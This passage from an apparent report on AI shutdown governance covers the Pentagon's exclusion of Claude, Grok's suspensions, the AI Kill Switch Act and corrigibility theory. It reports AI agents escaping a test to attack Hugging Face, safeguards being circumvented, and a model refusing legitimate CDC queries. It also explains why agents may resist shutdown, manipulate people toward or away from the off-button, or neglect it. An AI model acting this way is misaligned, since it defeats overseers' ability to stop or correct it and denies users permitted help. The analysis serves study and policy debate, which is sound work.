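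Removing the supplier's switch also creates a risk. If Claude started giving military analysts wrong information about targets, Anthropic would not see it and could not intervene. Only the department and its contractors could stop the model, and in a war they would have the strongest reasons to keep using it. People outside the military would have to trust them to notice the fault and act on it.

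Developers can also limit a model by training it to refuse certain requests. These refusals need no connection to the developer, so they work on a sealed military network, but the model may also refuse when the developer would rather it answered. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Refusing to answer questions about a virus could be a useful safeguard when a stranger asks, but a serious failure when the person asking is trying to contain an outbreak.

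### Opposite rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. Lin heard the case about a 2010 procurement law, which allows the department to exclude a supplier if "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

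She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them publicly, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which she cited as evidence of the real motive.

The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the act covers "any person", whether or not an adversary, who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. In passages quoted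 in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

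On the majority's reading, a supplier can manipulate a product by training it to refuse. Training it to stop under conditions the customer has not chosen might also count as manipulation. The court did not decide that question, and it relied on the unresolved contract dispute as well as on the training. But a developer that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to leave out safeguards that the Pentagon has not approved.

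Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic argued the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by the end of November, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 act, although Lin had struck down the other designation.

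### Hours for civilian offices, months for the Pentagon

Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration removed Anthropic's models from a platform it runs for other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. Lin's injunction later that month lifted the order to civilian agencies but did not require them to use Claude again.

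The Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the department kept using Claude to support American operations in the war with Iran, which began around the time of the designation. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

The Pentagon's delay is hard to reconcile with its warning. If Anthropic had been likely to disable Claude during an operation, using it for six more months, including during a war, would have been reckless. Either officials thought the danger was smaller than Michael had written, or they thought removing Claude suddenly would do more harm. The second explanation is plausible because Claude was built into classified systems. A company that has let its accounts clerks go would have similar trouble suddenly removing the AI that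 does their work.

Contractors were unsure what they had to stop. Hegseth's announcement barred them from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Justice Department later took a narrower position in court, saying contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for some military systems, according to a legal summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business.

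### Grok's stoppages and national blocks

Grok's owner had a switch that worked quickly once he used it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed the software that prepares posts on X for Grok. xAI later said the change revived old instructions for Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it answered. Grok began to praise Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

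xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok's public replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. The model kept running, as did private chats and other products built on it. xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the problem and then restored the replies. They were back by 12 July, when the company apologised, so the stoppage lasted at most four days. In the meantime, xAI had launched a new model, Grok 4.

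xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Musk had complained that Grok was too left-wing, and a few days earlier the company had openly added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. It removed that line on 8 July as well. Outsiders cannot tell how much each instruction contributed, because xAI investigated itself.

On 9 July a court in Ankara ordered a block on Grok content in Turkey because the chatbot had produced vulgar insults against President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk, and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The order required the telecommunications regulator to make about 50 posts inaccessible in the country. Grok itself kept working there, although some early reports described the order as a ban on the chatbot.

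In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok nationwide because it was producing sexual images of people without their consent. Since late December, X users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it had posted the resulting images publicly.

| Country | Block began | Block ended | Basis for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | X set out its safeguards in a letter, and the ministry could block Grok again |
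| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | The regulator accepted that X had added safeguards |
| Philippines | about 16 January | 21 January | xAI agreed to remove its image-editing tools there |

X itself stayed online in all three countries, and users could still reach Grok through a virtual private network, which hides their location. The blocks also cut off access to Grok's harmless functions, such as translation.

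xAI had begun to restrict the feature on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying customers. The British government objected that this turned an unlawful service into a premium one. On 14 January the company said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes, but journalists soon produced such images with the separate Grok app. The company took about two weeks to make a partial repair, compared with 16 hours in July, although it could have switched off image editing altogether at any time.

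### Disagreement about when to stop

The governments that blocked Grok in January could name a harm that almost every country condemns and tell xAI what to change, so they could lift the blocks within weeks. Countries don't agree in the same way about the harm behind the Turkish order, since insulting a president is a crime in Turkey but protected speech in the United States. No incident preceded the Pentagon's action against Claude, which was based on what Anthropic might do and what it had refused to sign.

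People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to switch a system off. As with the payment agent, the decision depends on how much harm a stop would do compared with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a commander and a human rights group both think there is a 10% chance that a targeting system is faulty. The commander believes that losing the system in battle would do half as much harm as the fault, so he should stop it only if the chance is above 50%. The group believes that stopping it would do a twentieth as much harm as the fault, so it should want a stop if the chance is above 5%. More testing would settle their disagreement only if it moved the chance below 5% or above 50%.

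The people with the power to decide usually have something to gain. Michael assessed the risk Anthropic posed while negotiating a contract with it. Musk owned both the chatbot and the network that published its posts, and he was about to launch a new version. Anthropic also had an interest in telling the court that it could not interfere with Claude, although its claim is more credible because the government did not contradict it. These interests give opponents an easy reason to reject whatever the decision-maker says, though they do not prove bad faith.

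Suspicion then affects how people interpret every later step. Lin saw retaliation where the D.C. Circuit saw a reasonable precaution, and Hegseth treated the second ruling as complete vindication. When British ministers threatened action over Grok's images, Musk accused them of looking for an excuse to censor. His accusation did not answer the complaint about the images, but governments sometimes use child protection as a pretext, and a company can exploit that. On 12 January, two days after Indonesia's block, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its own networks. People who thought Claude was excluded for political reasons could call this a double standard.

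War makes people more reluctant to interfere. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Out of caution, the court left the ban in place and the Pentagon kept Claude running. Both preferred not to disturb what was already happening, and that preference is a poor guide to whether a system is safe.

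An election creates similar pressure with a fixed date. After Joe Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states. The error lasted for more than a week, and officials from five states complained to Musk. X then made Grok direct users to an official voting website. Three months before the vote, this narrow correction was enough. If someone had found such an error the night before the vote, leaving Grok on could have misled voters, while switching it off would have looked to some of them like silencing one side, because Musk was openly supporting Donald Trump.

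Foreign users have the least control. Malaysia could keep its residents from using Grok, but only xAI could stop someone abroad from using it to make sexual images of a Malaysian woman. Allied governments had the reverse problem in June, when they lost Mythos 5 because of Washington's order against Anthropic, a decision they had no part in. A country that used an American company's hosted model in its military would have better grounds for Michael's fear than the Pentagon had, because the US government could order the company to cut off that country's access.

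### Rules for using the switch, and the time they take

Officials could set the criteria for a stop in advance, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading after a 7% fall. This should work fairly well for harms that people can recognise on sight, such as sexual images of children. It works less well when the criterion is a phrase like "supply chain risk", which two courts applied to the same conduct with opposite results. Criteria can also become a formality. The 2010 law required Hegseth to determine in writing that no milder measure was available. Lin found that he had signed a statement saying so, but saw no sign that the department had considered any. Considering the alternatives properly would have taken longer than the two working days between his announcement and the designation.

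Another remedy is to give the decision to somebody with no stake in it. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, saying that a reorganisation had given his office the task. An outsider, however, may need hours or days to understand a system that its operators already know. Independence does not end the suspicion either. Commentators noted which presidents had nominated the judges, even though a Republican nominee wrote the dissent.

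A stop could also require several people to agree. In an invented example, three officials can each order a stop. In an emergency, each has a 90% chance of being available and agreeing within half an hour. When there is no emergency, each has a 5% chance of wanting a stop, by mistake or for political reasons. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Necessary stop happens in half an hour | Unjustified stop happens |
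|---|---|---|
| Any one can order it | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Two must agree | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.01% |

Requiring two out of three officials to agree slows a stop only slightly and prevents most unjustified stops. Requiring all three makes more than a quarter of necessary stops come too late. The figures for unjustified stops are too low if the officials share a superior, as Hegseth and Michael did, because one instruction from the president could lead all of them to approve a stop. The rule protects against abuse only if the officials answer to different people, such as the operator, a regulator and a court, but such officials are harder to gather on a conference call at night.

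Reviewing an order to stop a system afterwards doesn't delay the stop. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 27 days after Trump's order and gave her final ruling after six months. That may be soon enough for a chatbot, but customers who have moved to another supplier may not come back, and a later ruling can't change the outcome of a battle. A law could shorten the wait by letting one official order a stop that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless an independent panel renews it. But an official could still use those 72 hours to silence a system just before an election.

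## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown laws

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let one official order a company to stop an AI system, and the order would have no expiry date. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. When officials wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, they had to use export law.

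### Who would have to keep a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers any company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, offers it to others as a hosted service or in a similar way, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A software firm that earns enough from a product built on another company's model could therefore need its own switch.

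The first threshold is set in dollars, so which models it covers depends on the price of computing. A model that used $150 million of computing could fall outside the law if cloud prices halved. The Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year and could correct for this.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model's inference, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not define a shutdown or mention training, although OpenAI's agents had learned some of their behaviour during training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more precise. By Perez's account, developers would have needed a way to halt training, the finished model, and any modified versions they still controlled.

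The bill does not set a maximum time for stopping a system or require companies to rehearse a stop. The department could add both requirements in its rules, which it would have to issue within 90 days of the law's enactment. Its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build their switches before seeing them.

Another clause could weaken the duty considerably. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed during a crisis if it repaired the switch within those 30 days.

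### What would justify an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include a system or an employee interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of damage.

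A loss of control would also count, and the bill sets no minimum harm for it. A system need only pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this might cover a payment agent that skipped difficult invoices to finish sooner. The department would have to decide which of many small faults deserved its attention.

The bill is much narrower in another respect, because it allows an emergency order only after an incident. It probably would not have authorised the June shutdown, even though the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as an answer to the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but officials had not shown that the model had caused deaths or large losses, hidden anything from a monitor or pursued a goal of its own. The department could write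 rules for milder measures where there is a credible risk of an incident. But if it had to wait for the incident before giving an emergency order, the order could not prevent harm that happens all at once.

### From the order to the courts

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable". It would preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review.

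The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

The bill sets no conditions for restarting a system. Aviation law is more developed on this point. Perez recounts that the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established their cause. It lifted the order 20 months later, once it had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. An AI company under a shutdown order would not know what it had to prove. Anthropic was in a similar position in June.

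Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would have a strong financial reason to obey. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more by stopping than by paying the penalty, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

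### The Hugging Face incident under the bill

On a narrow reading, the bill would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. No customer could use that model, and OpenAI had earned nothing from it. The agents were also taking a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

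On a broad reading, the revenue test applies to a company's large AI systems as a whole. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million from its published models, so it would be a covered company and would have to be able to stop any of its covered systems, including unreleased ones. The testing exclusion would no longer apply once the agents left their test environment and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part.

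Under the narrow reading of the revenue test, a model that goes on sale in June would not be covered until at least the following January, because it earned nothing in the calendar year before its release. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in the summer of 2026, would have been exempt. A court would probably hesitate to conclude that Congress wrote a law for the most powerful AI systems but left out almost every new one.

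The testing exclusion is harder to interpret. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which doesn't really describe agents on another company's servers. But it does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on their test throughout, since METR and Redwood Research concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the program that graded it.

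The likely purpose of the exclusion favours the broad reading. Without it, companies would have to report every simulated act of sabotage in their own laboratories, which might discourage them from testing. That concern does not apply to a real break-in. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the Hugging Face incident, but it describes future cases as ones where a "deployed" model goes rogue. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists the question as unresolved. Congress could settle it by stating that a test ends when the system acts on computers belonging to someone outside the test.

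Even on the broad reading, a government order would have come late. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last copy it found. If the 15 days had started with the security alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the data theft began. Before 20 July the department would not have known which company to give an order to, so it could at best have shortened the final nine days of the incident.

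The duty to maintain a switch might have helped more, because a company cannot stop every running copy of a model unless it knows where the copies are. OpenAI was still finding copies on 29 July.

European law has a similar problem with such incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report them has important limits and that regulators should interpret it in light of its purpose. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May involving RubyGems, perhaps partly because the law was unclear.

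### Other shutdown laws and proposals

The main alternatives differ in who could order a stop and how much of the system it would reach.

| Law or proposal | Who could order a stop | What would stop | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Inference, access, one account or the whole system | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | An advanced model | Denied fast passage in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
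| California's SB 1047 | The developer, on conditions set in advance | Training, the model and derivatives it controls | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Newsom's executive order | Not yet decided | A frontier model | Recommendations due on 16 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system | That system | Enacted, but the duties are postponed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The model's availability on the market | Enacted |
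| South Korea's informatisation act | The head of any central government agency | An information system or service | Enacted |
| Vietnam's AI law | The responsible state agencies | A system after a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act would require an off switch but leave companies in control of it. Its sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The Senate can still take up the bill through the ordinary legislative process, according to Sabah's *ABD Senatosunda,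 'yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu' yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi*.

A company usually understands its own system better than a government department does and can act sooner, but it loses money by stopping. Mike Litvinenko, a company founder quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, wants laboratories to have an emergency stop but would not leave the power with them alone. The AI Kill Switch Act follows this approach, since a company could act before any order arrived.

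Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom's order of 18 September revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) explains that the order gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a switch was feasible. The order does not require one, and any requirement would still need a change in state law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named the experts who would help carry out the order on 23 September.

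Under California's proposal, an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The federal AI Kill Switch Act lacks this provision. The only check it requires the department to make comes after an order, when a broken switch has already caused a delay. California is also considering whether to name loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack in its reporting rules. Naming them would avoid much of the argument about testing.

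California's law on frontier models requires companies to report dangerous incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal bill would allow 15 days. But as Perez points out, California's law does not tell the office that receives the report what to do with it, or give the office authority to interrupt a model.

The EU divides responsibility for stopping AI systems among companies and authorities. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can stop it. A company using the system must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can operate the stop control itself. A national authority can require the operator to withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules, but it may give the operator up to 15 working days to do so. The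 EU has postponed its high-risk rules, including these duties, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July.

A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, usually takes over the provider's duties. The original developer may still run the underlying model. Perez observes that the duty to act can therefore pass to a firm less able to stop the system.

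The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the fine can reach 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a very large company, this is a stronger threat than a penalty of $20 million a day for a week or two. However, the power concerns whether a model may be on the market, so it would be poorly suited to an internal test like OpenAI's.

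Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in only seven, all from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. California's provision is in a labelling law, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer removes the model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. South Korea's is closer to an emergency power, since any central agency can demand a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Perez doubts that it would work in practice, because so many officials hold the power and no institution coordinates them. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

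The AI Kill Switch Act has support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, backed a mandatory switch in October and hoped Congress could pass AI legislation after the November elections, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

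The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier AI, could restrict what California does in the meantime. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that one of the bill's sponsors hoped to combine it with other measures for a vote in December.

### Missing powers and missing technology

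Whether these laws would help depends on why people fail to stop harmful AI systems now. Perez's study of 1,213 incidents is the most detailed attempt to find out. He started with the 1,480 reported harms and near misses, dating back to 2003, that were in the AI Incident Database in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400, and Perez removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

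For each remaining incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether somebody could have stopped it. Their answers matched in 80% of cases on the first question and 60% on the second. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the two models' answers had matched, and changed five.

People or automatic mechanisms stopped an AI system in 241 incidents. A technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32 of these. Companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest. Microsoft, for example, took its abusive chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016.

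Nothing stopped the system in the other 972 incidents. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the remaining 632, Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle but that either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Authority was missing in 506, slightly more than half of the 972.

This finding depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and other harmful content on online platforms. He treated them as legal gaps because no adequate duty or remedy existed, though he accepted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to the screening problem would call many of them technical gaps.

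Deciding what counts as a stop is also hard. Perez counted it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. He did not count it when a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a child, because the harm was already done.

For laws about AI agents, the most useful result is how the missing element changed with the system's autonomy.

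| Kind of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

When agents could not be stopped in time, it was usually because nobody had built a way to stop them. This supports the AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies maintain a switch more than its provision letting the government use it. The evidence is thin, though, because only six of the 30 agents without the necessary technology were software, while 23 were vehicles or robots.

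### A switch as a target

A compulsory switch could become a target for attackers. Thousands of companies may depend on one model, and an attacker who controlled its switch could disrupt all of them without breaking into any of their systems. An attacker might also forge a shutdown order from the department, or trick a competitor's agent into misbehaving so that the department would issue a real one.

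Supporters can reply that much of this risk already exists. Anthropic cut off two models worldwide in an evening, so somebody could already have stolen the means to do it. The bill also gives the government no direct means of shutting down a model. The department would send an order for the company to carry out, which leaves time to call back and check that the order is genuine. A company could let one engineer suspend a single account but require two people to shut down a whole model.

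These precautions do not settle what should happen if the switch fails. OpenAI's Control Room blocks research when it stops working, so an attacker could halt research by knocking the Control Room offline. But if a model kept running when its switch failed, an attacker or a rogue agent would have a reason to disable the switch first. Blocking is probably right for research, but a hospital's system would do better to keep running while staff used a second, independent way to stop it. The bill leaves this choice open, and a single rule for every covered system would be a mistake.

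### Dependent services and open-weight models

A genuine order can also do damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of how businesses that rely on a model would keep operating if the government shut it down. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the department, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version.

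The emergency power has weaker protection. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the disruption a shutdown would cause. A severe incident could therefore justify a complete shutdown even if the model was helping to run a power grid. Congress could make the duty to consider infrastructure also apply to individual orders. SB 1047 would have made the developer weigh such disruption, and a developer is at least likely to know who its largest customers are.

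An order to a developer also has little effect on an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The bill covers companies that provide a system through a hosted service or "other similar mechanism", which may not include publishing the weights. It could cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from running a published model for customers. That company could stop its own copies, but private copies would keep running.

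A law can still be useful without reaching every model. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the weights of the models in the summer's two main cases, so an order to either company could have had an effect. When the department revises the definitions each year, it must also consider how developers release their weights. It could bring more publishers under the law this way, but no definition would give them a way to stop a copy on someone else's computer.

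## Corrigibility: designing a system that accepts shutdown

Shutdown laws assume that a company can stop its own system. In the cases so far, people had to deal with faulty equipment, slow decisions and other people, but no system is known to have resisted shutdown. A more capable system might resist if it understood that people could stop it and that this would keep it from its goal. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility using simplified models of an agent choosing among actions. When they write that an agent "prefers" an outcome, they describe how it chooses, not what it feels.

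### Why most goals favour staying on

The best-known argument comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He illustrated it in a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), with a robot that plays chess. Nobody has programmed the robot to protect itself. But once someone turns it off it plays no more games, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by the robot's own measure. Set out in steps, the argument is:

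1. A capable agent takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. For most goals, an agent achieves more by running than by shutting down.
3. The agent knows that people may shut it down, and it can prevent this at a cost smaller than the loss from a shutdown.
4. Therefore the agent will try to prevent the shutdown, unless something else in its goals outweighs this.

The third premise is false for many systems. *The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that does not know people could shut it down and cannot stop them. The conclusion also holds only by default, since Omohundro expected such drives "unless explicitly counteracted".

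*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a mathematical form of the argument that Turner and colleagues gave in 2021. An agent can enter one of two rooms, each of which offers further moves, or shut down permanently, which offers none. For most of the goals the agent might have, entering one of the rooms is the better choice because more of the possible outcomes are reached through the rooms.

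### What a corrigible agent must do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what it would take to counteract this default. A corrigible agent must at least tolerate people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or tell somebody that they are broken. When it changes its own code or creates other agents, it must preserve people's ability to correct the system. The invented company's payment agent, for example, would have to make sure its sub-agents stopped when it did.

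Corrigibility requires much more than obeying a shutdown command. An agent is not corrigible if it would stop on command but has persuaded the finance director not to give the command.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that had no reason to resist shutdown. They thought that penalising an agent for lying or for blocking the shutdown button would fail, because the agent would still gain by misleading people and would look for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

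### Paying the agent for a shutdown

Suppose the payment agent scores 10 points if it runs all day and 3 if the finance director stops it at noon. If she is certain to stop it, the agent gains 7 points by preventing her. If it thinks there is an even chance that she will, it expects to score 6.5 and would give up to 3.5 points to remove the risk.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, proposed paying the agent for the loss, a method known as utility indifference. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse,

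compensation = expected score if nobody presses the button − expected score if somebody does.

Here that is 10 − 3 = 7.

| Compensation | Score if it runs | Score if stopped | What the agent has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Prevent a stop, to gain 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | Neither prevent nor cause a stop |
| 9 | 10 | 12 | Cause a stop, to gain 2 |

Rewarding an agent too much for shutting down is dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its off-button might do something alarming to make a person press it. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless argues for building agents whose goal is to shut down, because such an agent would switch itself off instead of doing harm if it escaped control. They think the risk of manipulation is not so serious, and that an agent with access to its own off-button would not need to manipulate anyone.

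A fixed compensation of 7 would soon be wrong. If new work raised the score for running to 30, the agent would again have a reason to prevent shutdown. The formula therefore recalculates the compensation as circumstances change.

The compensation still gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it takes effort worth 0.1 to make sure the button also stops the sub-agents. If the agent makes that effort, it scores 9.9 whether or not the finance director stops it. If it doesn't, it scores 10 either way, so it skips the work. A penalty does not help. If the designers lower the score from 3 to −100 when a stop leaves sub-agents running, the compensation rises to 110 and the total is still 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent neglects the button no matter how small the effort saved or how large the penalty.

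They also found that the formula can give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects to score 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula bases the compensation for shutdown on the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place these are all heads. The agent therefore expects 10 and builds the arm. A more capable agent might arrange to have itself shut down after any disappointing result.

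Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second flaw. The neglect of the button looked harder to fix because it follows from the compensation itself. They did not find a solution, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem nine years later.

### Learning from interruptions

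Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studies agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and people then shut the robot down and carry it inside. Ignoring the walk outside, these interruptions cut the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, which unintentionally teaches the robot to stay indoors. A safely interruptible agent eventually learns to behave as if it will never be interrupted again. Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property because it values an action by the best move that could follow. Sarsa, another standard method, needs a small change because it uses the move that actually followed, even if that move was forced. The guarantee holds only in the long run and assumes that the designers chose the right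 rewards. It does not cover stops scheduled in advance, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether it could extend to policy-search methods, a family that includes much of the reinforcement learning now used on language models. An agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted also has no reason to keep its off switch working.

### Thornley's three theorems

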